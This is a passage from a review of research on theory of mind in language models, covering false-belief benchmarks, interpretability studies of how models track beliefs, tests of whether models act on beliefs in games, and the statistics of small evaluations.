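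It takes little theory of mind to know that a person opposite sees the other side of a die. The hard part is the arithmetic or mental rotation, which are auxiliary demands. The prompt also told models to answer without reasoning, and a person who wasn't allowed to stop and picture the table might do badly too. The 300 table questions are also not independent. GPT-5.1 could not write usable ones, so the researchers took five sets of examples and used a program to swap in different objects. A model that misreads one layout will get dozens of questions wrong.

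*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a different kind of benchmark, supports this reading. It keeps the open questions of a children's test and tells each story in stages, with feedback after some answers. A story counts as correct only if every answer is right. When the text contained everything needed to answer, GPT-4o, which CogToM also tested, got 86% of the perspective stories right and the newer GPT-5.4 got all of them, though there were only 21. On stories that required working out from a picture what someone could see, GPT-5.4 scored 54% and people scored 69%. Models seem to understand that people in different places see different things, but they often fail to work out what each person sees.

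CoMMET also shows that open questions can still reveal how models misread a character's beliefs. In one story, Leo asks his mother for a toy car, then shouts that he wants a robot instead, but she doesn't hear. The cars are sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag, because he thought she had heard him and took her apology to mean that there were no robots. Models most often explained that Leo believed she didn't know he had changed his mind, which wrongly attributes the reader's knowledge to Leo.

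From the text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of such stories completely right, GPT-5.4 48% and adults 25%. Across all the stories that needed no picture, their scores were 93%, 87% and 76%. The adults answered only a small sample, and the *CoMMET* paper attributes their errors to overthinking and missed details. People would be slow to mark nearly two thousand written answers for each model, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose marks had agreed closely with those of human experts. An earlier Gemini model had written the stories.

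## One false-belief experiment repeated on dozens of open models

EPITOME took its false-belief questions from an earlier experiment on GPT-3, reported in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers investigated how much of people's ability to reason about beliefs could come from language alone. Some psychologists think that children learn about other minds partly from verbs such as "know" and "believe", and from sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". Language models can help test this idea because they learn from text without meeting people or handling objects. In 2026, two studies gave the same passages to dozens of models with public weights, which also allow researchers to examine how these models reach their answers.

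### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

In one scenario, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen for some food, and Anna moves the book to the basket while he is out. He returns, wanting to read more. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the correct completion is "box".

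The researchers wrote twelve scenarios and varied each one in four ways:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| What Sean sees | he is in the kitchen during the move (false belief) | he watches the move, then goes to the kitchen (true belief) |
| Final sentence | "Sean thinks the book is in the" | "Sean goes to get the book from the" |
| First location in the text | box | basket |
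| Last location in the text | basket | box |

Each of the 12 scenarios varies four features with two options each, which gives 16 versions per scenario and 192 passages in total. Every passage mentions each location exactly twice. Sean goes to the kitchen in both the true-belief and false-belief versions, so a model can't tell them apart by whether he leaves the room.

The right answer is "box" in half the passages and "basket" in the other half, and the other three features do not predict which. Any rule that ignores what Sean saw will therefore score exactly 50%, even if it combines the other features, for example by answering "box" after "thinks" and "basket" after "goes to get".

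### The log-odds score

For each passage, the researchers looked up how likely the model was to continue with each of the two locations. They then calculated:

log-odds = log *p*(start) − log *p*(end)

The start is where Sean left the book, and the end is where Anna put it. If a model gives "box" a probability of 60% and "basket" 20%, the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1. Swapping the probabilities gives −1.1. Positive log-odds count as the answer "box" and negative log-odds as "basket".

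The score can reveal an effect that accuracy would miss. Suppose a model's log-odds are 3 when Sean misses the move and 1 when he sees it. The model answers "box" both times, so its accuracy is 50%, but its predictions still depend on what Sean saw. Trott and colleagues call a model sensitive to a character's knowledge if its log-odds are reliably lower for true beliefs than for false ones after allowing for the other three features, even if it gets many answers wrong.

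### GPT-3 and the adults

The main test used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. It was sensitive to what the character knew and answered 74.5% of the passages correctly. When the researchers let it choose any word instead of comparing two words, it scored 73.4%. The original davinci, a base model, scored 60.4%, and the smallest models did no better than chance. Some of text-davinci-002's success may therefore come from its extra training rather than from ordinary text.

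For the human baseline, 1,156 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, each read one passage and typed the missing word. They then answered two check questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got at least one of these wrong, along with a few others. Of the remaining 613, 82.7% had typed the correct word.

Human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's, when calculated for everyone who typed one of the two locations, including those who failed the checks. GPT-3 passed both checks on only 86% of items, but the researchers kept all its answers, so the comparison somewhat favours people. However, three-quarters of the wrong check answers named neither location, which suggests that many of the excluded participants were not reading or were bots.

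Trott and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's log-odds could explain people's answers. Adding information about what Sean saw to a statistical model that already included those log-odds considerably improved its predictions of people's answers. It should not have helped if people relied only on the kind of patterns GPT-3 had learned. The researchers concluded that some sensitivity to beliefs can come from language, but that people probably also rely on something else, such as an innate ability or social experience. GPT-3 was trained on over 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

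This argument assumes that GPT-3 had learned most of what text can teach about beliefs. The log-odds of a model that answered every passage correctly would closely follow what Sean saw, and might explain people's answers well. The result shows the limits of what one model learned from text, and text may contain more than that model learned.

### Forty-one open models

OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-002, so nobody can repeat the original test on it. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the 192 passages to 41 open-weight models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They compared the results with the answers of the same 613 people.

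Only 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to the character's knowledge. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters had the best score, 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's.

Larger models generally did better, with accuracy rising by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. After allowing for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect. But the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion one. The researchers also tested seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the smaller OLMo 2.

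The sentence-completion format may have put instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage, because their training prepares them to answer questions. When the researchers asked "Where does David think the wine is?" instead, the average score of these models rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best ones did not improve.

No model's log-odds fully explained the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. The best model's log-odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. The result for GPT-3 was much the same, and both results share a weakness, since a model that gets a quarter of the passages wrong is unlikely to explain the answers of people who do better.

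Stronger language models exist than the ones tested here. Trott and colleagues left out closed models because developers disclose too little about training for anyone to tell what those models learned from text alone. The models tested mostly date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer without reasoning first. In another study with similar stories, GPT-5 was almost certain of the right container. The 74.5% is therefore not an upper limit for language models, and the best models of 2026 might explain much more of the human effect.

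### What the word "thinks" does

Like people, the 41 models were more likely to name the original location when the final sentence contained "thinks", whether or not that answer was correct. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. But what the character had seen affected people's answers far more than those of any model.

The "thinks" effect probably comes from a convention of ordinary language. A speaker who knows the book is in the basket, and that Sean saw it go there, would normally say that Sean *knows* it is there. Saying that he *thinks* so suggests that he may be wrong. A model can learn this convention from text without tracking any particular character's beliefs.

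Kouwenhoven and colleagues examined the effect more closely by testing 17 open models from six families on the same passages. They found that "thinks" helps models with false beliefs and hurts them with true ones. OLMo 2 shows this clearly at the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table shows how often each size of OLMo 2 named the original location, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. A perfect model would name it in 100% of false-belief passages and 0% of true-belief ones.

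| Parameters | "Goes to get", false belief | "Goes to get", true belief | "Thinks", false belief | "Thinks", true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The 13-billion-parameter model nearly always named the original location after "thinks", even when the character had watched the object move, so its 94% on false beliefs is much less impressive than it looks. The 7-billion-parameter model was right about every true belief after "goes to get", but only because it almost never named the original location after those words.

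Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The table suggests a more favourable reading, in which larger models seem to make more use of what the character saw but also have a stronger general preference for the original location, which lowers their scores on true beliefs. With "goes to get", what the character saw changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers by 44 percentage points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 58. With "thinks", the changes were 13 and 33 points. What the character saw also affected GPT-3's log-odds more when the sentence did not contain "thinks".

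The same bias may explain why davinci-003, in Ullman's tests, was much surer that Mark *thought* the cat was still in the basket than that he would *look* there, even though Mark had moved it himself. Some of Ullman's altered prompts kept verbs such as "believes" and "thinks", which suggest that the character is mistaken. Having to ignore that suggestion is an auxiliary demand that also affects people.

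### Had the models seen the passages?

The developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and K2-V2 publish their training data, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could check it for contamination. The index of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, contained seven links to pages about the original experiment, but the archived copies did not include the passages. The researchers also found no exact matches in the post-training examples for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, about three million of them for OLMo 3 alone.

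The researchers did not search academic papers because they thought these were unlikely to contain the passages, but the 2022 paper prints two versions of Sean's story in full. A couple of known passages out of 192 would hardly change the results. More seriously, a search for exact text cannot show whether a model has learned the general plot from other retellings of the Sally-Anne story, as the researchers suspect the largest OLMo 2 has. They could not run such a search for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

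### Instruction and reasoning training

Two of the three researchers, Kouwenhoven and van Duijn, had also worked on the 2023 Leiden study, which suggested that instruction tuning strengthens perspective-taking because it rewards cooperation. This time they could compare base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same model families.

Instruction tuning somewhat weakened the effect of "thinks", mainly because models improved on false-belief passages with "goes to get". Reasoning training strengthened the effect, and models that had it did worse on those passages and on true-belief ones.

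Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that both kinds of training improved accuracy overall. But in their statistical model, the effect of training can vary between types of passage, so the reported gains may apply only to false beliefs with "thinks". For reasoning training, the gain was 0.74 on a log-odds scale, and the adjustments for "goes to get" and for true beliefs were −1.09 and −0.93. If the gain applies only to that type, reasoning training lowered accuracy on at least two of the other three.

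The test was also unusual for reasoning models, because the researchers measured the probabilities of the two locations immediately after the passage, so the models could not reason before answering. The results are therefore weak evidence of how such models perform in normal use. But they resemble o3-mini's results on ToMi, where it could reason at length and still got most true-belief questions wrong.

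OLMo 2's developers also release versions saved during training, so researchers can check when each ability appears. The 7-billion-parameter model could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones after about 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It needed at least 300 billion to do consistently better than chance on the belief passages, and even then its scores went up and down. The effect of "thinks" appeared during pre-training, before any instruction tuning.

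Later training on example answers, and on comparisons between better and worse answers, helped the smaller OLMo 2 models somewhat with false beliefs. It made little difference on true beliefs at most model sizes and made the 32-billion-parameter model clearly worse at them. These results give the Leiden hypothesis little support, because the models should have improved on both kinds of belief if rewarding cooperation had taught them to take a character's perspective.

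### Adding and removing "thinks"

To test whether the final sentence caused these errors, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned OLMo 2. At any point in the text, a model's activity is a vector, or long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this vector at the end of each "thinks" passage and of the matching "goes to get" passage, and called the average difference a "think vector". They then added it to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model read other passages. For each scenario, they calculated the think vector from the other eleven, so that it could not carry details of the story being tested.

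Adding the vector to "goes to get" passages made the model behave more as if it had read "thinks". Its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy on false beliefs and raised it on true ones, whichever final sentence the passage had. The exception was false-belief passages that already contained "thinks", where adding the vector lowered accuracy, perhaps because accuracy was already near the maximum and the addition only disrupted it.

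The experiment shows that the model's activity contains a signal pushing it towards the original location, and that the choice of final sentence affects this signal. It is less clear whether the meaning of "think" causes this effect, because the two sentences also differ in their prepositions ("in" and "from") and only one describes an action. The researchers suggest repeating the test with verbs such as "believe" and "assume".

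### How models look up a belief

Steering can show that a signal matters, but it does not explain how a model gets from the story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B and two other models. In their stories, one character might fill an opaque container with beer and another might fill a second container with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a particular container holds. The model appears to work like this:

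1. It labels each character, container and drink as first or second, in the order they appear.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the labels of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question names a character and a container, it finds the matching labels and retrieves "first drink" or "second drink".
4. It then looks up which drink that was.

The researchers tested this by copying activity at the end of one prompt into the same place in another. The correct answer to the receiving prompt was "coffee", the second drink in its story, and the correct answer to the other prompt was "tea", the first drink in its story. When they copied activity from any of layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was wrong for both prompts but was the first drink in the receiving story. When they copied it from after layer 56, the answer was "tea". The middle layers were therefore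 carrying the label "first drink", and only later layers carried the word itself.

This is strong evidence that the model follows a procedure, because a simple association between words would not produce "beer". When a story adds that one character can see the other's actions, the model uses another label to include those actions. But the stories include explicit statements of who can see whom, and the researchers studied only examples that the model answered correctly.

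Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how models keep beliefs apart from facts. If Anna believes a red cup is blue, a capable model answers "blue" about her belief and "red" about the cup. The researchers found a small part of the model's activity that holds the colour but barely distinguishes belief from fact. The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real cup, roughly 90% as well.

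Another part of the model's activity at the end of the question selects which colour it gives. When the researchers replaced this part with the corresponding activity from a prompt about a different object of a third colour, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the real one every time, and never became the third colour. This happened in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing the part that selects beliefs reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero.

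Most of these tests stated Anna's belief outright, which makes them easier than a Sally-Anne story. But Steele and colleagues found that when the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, it represented that belief largely in the same place as a stated one.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

None of this shows whether the machinery is specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues investigated this by studying attention heads, the small units in each layer of a model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920 of them.

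In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob later drives it to Juniper Lane, either after she has gone or while she is watching. The researchers ran the model on two matched prompts, took a single head's output at the end of one prompt, and substituted it at the same place in the other. They then measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two streets. Repeating this for every head gave a profile of 1,920 scores.

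The researchers used different pairs of prompts to separate two steps, responding to an outdated belief and fetching the answer. In some pairs, only one prompt involved an outdated belief, and they swapped the streets so that the right answer stayed the same. In others, both beliefs were outdated or neither was, and only the answer differed. The heads that responded to outdated beliefs were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, while those that fetched the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both the belief's status and the answer changed, adding the two profiles predicted the result with a correlation of 0.98. Google's Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern.

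In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it. In the code version, a list is either an independent copy of another list or a second name for it. The profiles of heads that respond to outdated information were similar in all three tasks:

| Tasks compared | Correlation between profiles |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 |
| Beliefs and code | 0.90 |
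| Photographs and code | 0.85 |

Similar profiles show that the same heads matter, but those heads could still carry different information. The researchers therefore also shifted the activity of 22 heads that respond to outdated beliefs, and found substantial but incomplete overlap. A shift calculated from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than one calculated from beliefs. The shift calculated from beliefs transferred less well. It had 68% of the effect of the shift calculated from photographs on questions about photographs, and 36% of the effect of the shift calculated from code on questions about code.

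The signal also seems to guide the attention of later heads. When the researchers subtracted it from false-belief prompts, those heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, but the model still answered 94% of these prompts correctly, down from 97%. Adding the signal to true-belief prompts reduced accuracy more, from 93% to 64%. Other parts of the model must also help determine the answer. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal selects the old or the current value, and that the lookup described by Prakash and colleagues then retrieves it.

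In these stories, the answer to a false-belief question is always the location mentioned first, a flaw that Trott's passages were designed to avoid. A head might therefore respond to that position instead of to an outdated belief. The researchers could separate the two possibilities only in code, where the heads' activity depended much more on whether the list was a copy than on the item's position. Swapping the heads' outputs still changed the answers when the correct answer was at the same position in both prompts. Position alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a direct test would use stories that vary the order in which locations are mentioned.

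The method finds attention heads that matter to these particular tasks, so the shared machinery does not rule out other machinery specific to beliefs, which brain imaging suggests people have. The study also covers only first-order beliefs, three story templates and a single change in each story. A harder test would be a story in which a character sees an object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is back in its old place.

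*Mechanist* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports a few "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, a small base model, and similar ones in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo. These heads formed during pre-training, as did the abilities that declined when the researchers disabled them. But the tasks contrasted beliefs with general knowledge about the world, so the same heads could also be important for answering questions about outdated photographs. Disabling them while the model answers such questions would show whether they are specific to beliefs.

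## SimpleToM and repeated games: whether models act on the beliefs they report

People who understand that Sally is mistaken will usually also expect her to look in the wrong place, but psychologists can't assume the same of language models. On BigToM, for example, GPT-4 was right more often about what characters believed than about what they would do. Several studies since 2024 have examined this gap directly, some by asking paired questions about a story and others by having the model itself act in a game.

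### Three questions about mouldy chips

For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see into the closed can.

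| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question. GPT-5 did worse on the last two questions than the older o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, so the gap has not closed steadily over time. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent than the models.

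In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its written reasoning started from the danger of the snake and did not address whether the neighbour knew about it.

The scores for the third question are hard to interpret because the character is always unaware and the action is always reasonable. A model that answered "no" to both yes-or-no questions would score 100% on awareness and 0% on judgement, and Claude 3 Opus came close, with 98.3% and 9.6%. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question on three models, and none scored above 30%, but rewording would not remove a tendency to disapprove of anything involving mouldy food. The second question is better evidence of a gap because it asks the model to choose between two specific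 actions.

Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, and GPT-4o to 82.8% and 42.2%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped less, but when the instruction also told it to consider what each person was or wasn't aware of, it scored about 87% on both questions. The models could evidently use the belief once prompted to consider it. But since every character in the test is unaware of something, these hints also point towards the right answer. Stories in which Mary has read a warning about the mould would show whether the hints make models track what she knows or just assume that she doesn't know about it.

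Few benchmarks allow such a direct comparison. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) sorts questions from other benchmarks into the same two kinds, explicit and applied, but for OpenToM it has to use questions about characters' attitudes in place of explicit ones.

### Whether GPT-4o's inferences fit together

Someone with a theory of how minds work can use it both to predict an action from a belief and to infer a belief from an action. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o has a single theory of this kind, even one that differs from people's. GPT-4o's answers were close to people's on a simple task, but it failed a second task with the same logical structure. Its predictions of people's actions also often disagreed with its inferences about their mental states.

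The 2025 abstract concludes that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a theory of mind. In a later version, Muchovej and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that it does not come from an "abstract or consistent" one. The second wording fits the evidence better, because inconsistent answers could also come from several narrower models of minds that each work in some situations. Both versions concern a model from 2024 that answers without reasoning first.

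### Predicting an opponent and beating one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them. Researchers rarely separate the two in people, because a person who expects an opponent to play rock will normally play paper.

Riemer's group had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. In early tests, the models chose the three moves about equally often. This is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent because it can't be exploited, but it makes little sense once the opponent has played rock fifty times in a row.

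The researchers measured adaptation by regret, the sum over all rounds of *r*\* − *r*, where *r*\* is what the best strategy would have earned in a round and *r* is what the model earned. A win earns one point, a tie zero and a loss minus one, so choosing at random against this opponent gives an average regret of one point per round. They also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

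| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but still played about as badly as someone choosing at random. These predictions were easy for a model trained to continue text, because it only had to repeat the word that appeared in every earlier round. When the researchers asked Mixtral for the prediction as a question, its accuracy fell to 60%, and with step-by-step reasoning it was 34%, about the same as guessing. Much of the gap between predicting and acting may therefore come from the difference in prompt format.

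Some of the poor play was also unrelated to predicting the opponent. Even when the prompt stated the opponent's next move, Llama 3 70B lost 0.24 points per round, nearly three times as much as the learning program, which had to discover the payoffs. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to trouble reasoning over long prompts, which is an auxiliary demand. Under their definition, it still counts as a failure of functional theory of mind, while the program, which only keeps a table of past results, does almost perfectly. They accept this because they define the ability by the problem it solves, not by how a system solves it.

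A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 showed the opposite pattern. It predicted only 64% of the fixed opponent's moves, but its regret against that opponent was just 0.07. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that played tit-for-tat. Good predictions therefore did not guarantee good play, and they were not needed for it against the fixed opponent, the simplest case.

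### Depth of reasoning in two games

Newer models adapt much better. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents, each a separate run of one of a few models. In the inspection game, an employee works or shirks while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices.

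To estimate how deeply each group reasoned, the researchers fitted three formal models to its choices:

1. In reinforcement learning, the player repeats whatever has paid off and has no picture of the opponent.
2. In fictitious play, the player estimates how often the employer inspects and chooses the best reply.
3. In influence play, the player also allows for how the employer will react to the player's own choices.

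The learning model that best predicts a player's held-out choices indicates how deeply that player reasons. Influence play was the best fit for the 67 people in this game and for GPT-5, which earned about as much as they did. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time, which made them easy to catch, and reinforcement learning fitted them best. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 predict the employer's choice before each round, it earned as much as people, and influence play became the best fit.

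These fits describe a pattern of choices but can be misleading about what produced it. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned far more when it had to make predictions, and influence play fitted its choices best too. But its predictions were right less than half the time, so it is very unlikely to have gained by reading the employer correctly. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped just by making Gemini less predictable.

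The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs with three levels of reasoning. A level-0 program does not model the other player, a level-1 program reasons about a level-0 player, and a level-2 program reasons about a level-1 player. The right response is to reason one level deeper than the opponent. The 184 people in this game played 40 rounds against each program. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with letters because models have biases about the familiar words.

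GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. A further formal model estimates, round by round, what level a player takes the opponent to be. Its estimates suggest that GPT-5 usually reasoned at the right depth against every program, while people clearly did so only against the simplest one. DeepSeek earned less than people and did much worse against more sophisticated opponents.

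This is good evidence that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent, which the models in Riemer's study mostly failed to do. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 understands opponents better than people do. People had three seconds to choose each move and had to remember the earlier ones, while GPT-5 could reason before each move and had the history in its prompt. Within each group, players who more often reasoned at the right depth did not score significantly higher, so the estimated depth may explain only a small part of GPT-5's advantage.

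### The same beliefs as questions and as goals

Neither game tells us whether a model that answers false-belief questions well will also act well. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this by turning ExploreToM's stories around. Instead of reading what happened and saying what Olivia believes, the model has to *make* Olivia believe something, for example by sending her out of the room before moving an object. Each goal also has a matching story with questions about the same beliefs. These figures, calculated from the paper's counts, cover the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

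| Model | All questions right | Goal achieved | Achieved, if questions right | Achieved, if any question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

Ranking the four models by goals reverses their order on the questions. The differences between the question scores are small, but the scores were no use for predicting how well these models would act. Even for a single model, correct answers about a set of beliefs only modestly raised the chance of bringing those beliefs about.

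GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the human participants, who did the tasks by dragging figures around a screen. Its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than theirs did. The other three models may have struggled partly with planning, since several beliefs have to hold at once when the model has finished.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) used a game that needs hardly any planning. The model's teammate, B, puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and another player replaces it with a ball. The host is about to ask B what is in the bag, and a correct answer will earn the team a point. The model can tell B about the ball, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. If B had seen the swap, the model should pass.

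Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at this when they had to act without reasoning first. When asked directly, some of the more successful models named the object B wrongly expected in 99.7% of cases, but they chose the right action in only 64% of scenarios that mixed true and false beliefs. The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the direct question covered only false beliefs, while the models' typical mistake was telling B something B already believed. On a simpler set of scenarios about whether B knew what was in the bag, the scores were 95% for direct answers and 89% for actions.

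The models could also act on beliefs that were spelled out for them. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, the score rose from 64% to 97%, much as the reminders had raised scores on SimpleToM. When they reasoned in writing, the best models were nearly perfect at the original task.

### Whether higher scores improve conversations

Developers who train a model on theory-of-mind benchmarks presumably hope that it will also deal better with people. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took four techniques that raise benchmark scores and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two change the prompt, and the other two train the model further, one of them with ExploreToM's method. They then tested the models in simulated conversations with users.

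None of the techniques significantly improved results when the user wanted help with mathematics, physics, code or editing a document. In counselling conversations, the prompting techniques raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58, with a clear gain in empathy. The training techniques lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct, by as much as 0.4 points. The researchers also had 100 people chat with the models about a personal problem and rank the models' replies. The participants showed no significant preference for the improved versions.

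The result for mathematics and code is weak evidence against the techniques, since a model can fail at algebra however well it understands the user. The counselling results are more relevant, because understanding the other person is most of the task. The techniques helped there, but too little for users to notice reliably. The training techniques may have taught models little that could transfer, since training on ExploreToM's stories had not helped a model even with FANToM's written conversations.

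## Strengths and weaknesses of the two approaches compared

Benchmark suites and adapted tests share one problem, which is that a higher score may not lead to better conversations. Most of their other weaknesses differ, largely because a suite has thousands of items and an adapted test has a few dozen. The table describes typical cases:

| | Benchmark suites | Adapted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | many situations, often only about beliefs | few situations, sometimes several abilities |
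| Precision | a few points either way | often ten points or more either way |
| Controls | a program balances irrelevant features | researchers write variants to test one explanation |
| Human baseline | adults, often on a sample of items | often the same items, sometimes with children |
| Contamination | public files can enter training data | classic items are in print, but easy to rewrite |
| Scoring | automatic, for short answers | people can grade explanations |
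| Main cost | writing and checking items | grading answers, recruiting participants |

Some studies don't fit the general pattern for their approach. Street's group used only seven stories but had a baseline of 29,259 adults, and *CoMMET* uses open-ended questions on a large scale by having another model mark the answers.

### Coverage

A suite can include far more situations than an adapted test without covering more kinds of mental state. In *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace this narrowness to psychology, where 75.5% of the roughly 220 children's tests in the ATOMS inventory measure only beliefs. ToMi and Kosinski's tasks also focus on beliefs.

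Both approaches also tend to make the test-taker an observer. Wang and colleagues cite a review in which 17 of 23 classic tests ask only about interactions between other people. In a 2023 survey of work on models, 12 of 21 papers also asked only about such interactions, and only three had the model take part.

Hu and colleagues doubt that adding more abilities to the list will ever be enough, comparing it to testing whether someone can multiply by giving them every possible multiplication problem. They are right that broad coverage doesn't prove a general ability, but a broad test is still good at finding weaknesses that nobody predicted. For example, GPT-4's false-belief scores gave little reason to expect it to fail ToMBench's questions about the robot Tinklo.

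### How much a score varies by chance

Suppose a model gets 30 of 40 items right, a score of 75%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. The standard error measures how much the score would vary from one such sample to another. It equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of items. Here it is 6.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is 62% to 88%. For the same score on 8,000 independent items, the interval is only about one point either way.

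The confidence-interval formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT) is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when a model answers every question correctly, as GPT-4 did on Moghaddam and Honey's sixteen belief stories.

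Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval as one alternative, which has a width above zero even for a perfect score. It runs from about 60% to 86% for a score of 30 out of 40, and from 81% to 100% for 16 out of 16.

Comparing two models requires even more items. If both score about 75% on 40 items, a difference between their scores has to be about 19 points to be statistically significant. Researchers can detect smaller differences by comparing the models item by item, since items that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a difference of about 13 points is enough. With 8,000 independent items, about one point is enough.

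Repeating the same questions has limited benefit. In Miller's example, items are spread evenly from those the model never gets right to those it always does, and even unlimited repeats would help no more than tripling the number of items. Strachan's fifteen runs per test therefore captured nearly all the benefit of repetition, but they could not make up for having few stories.

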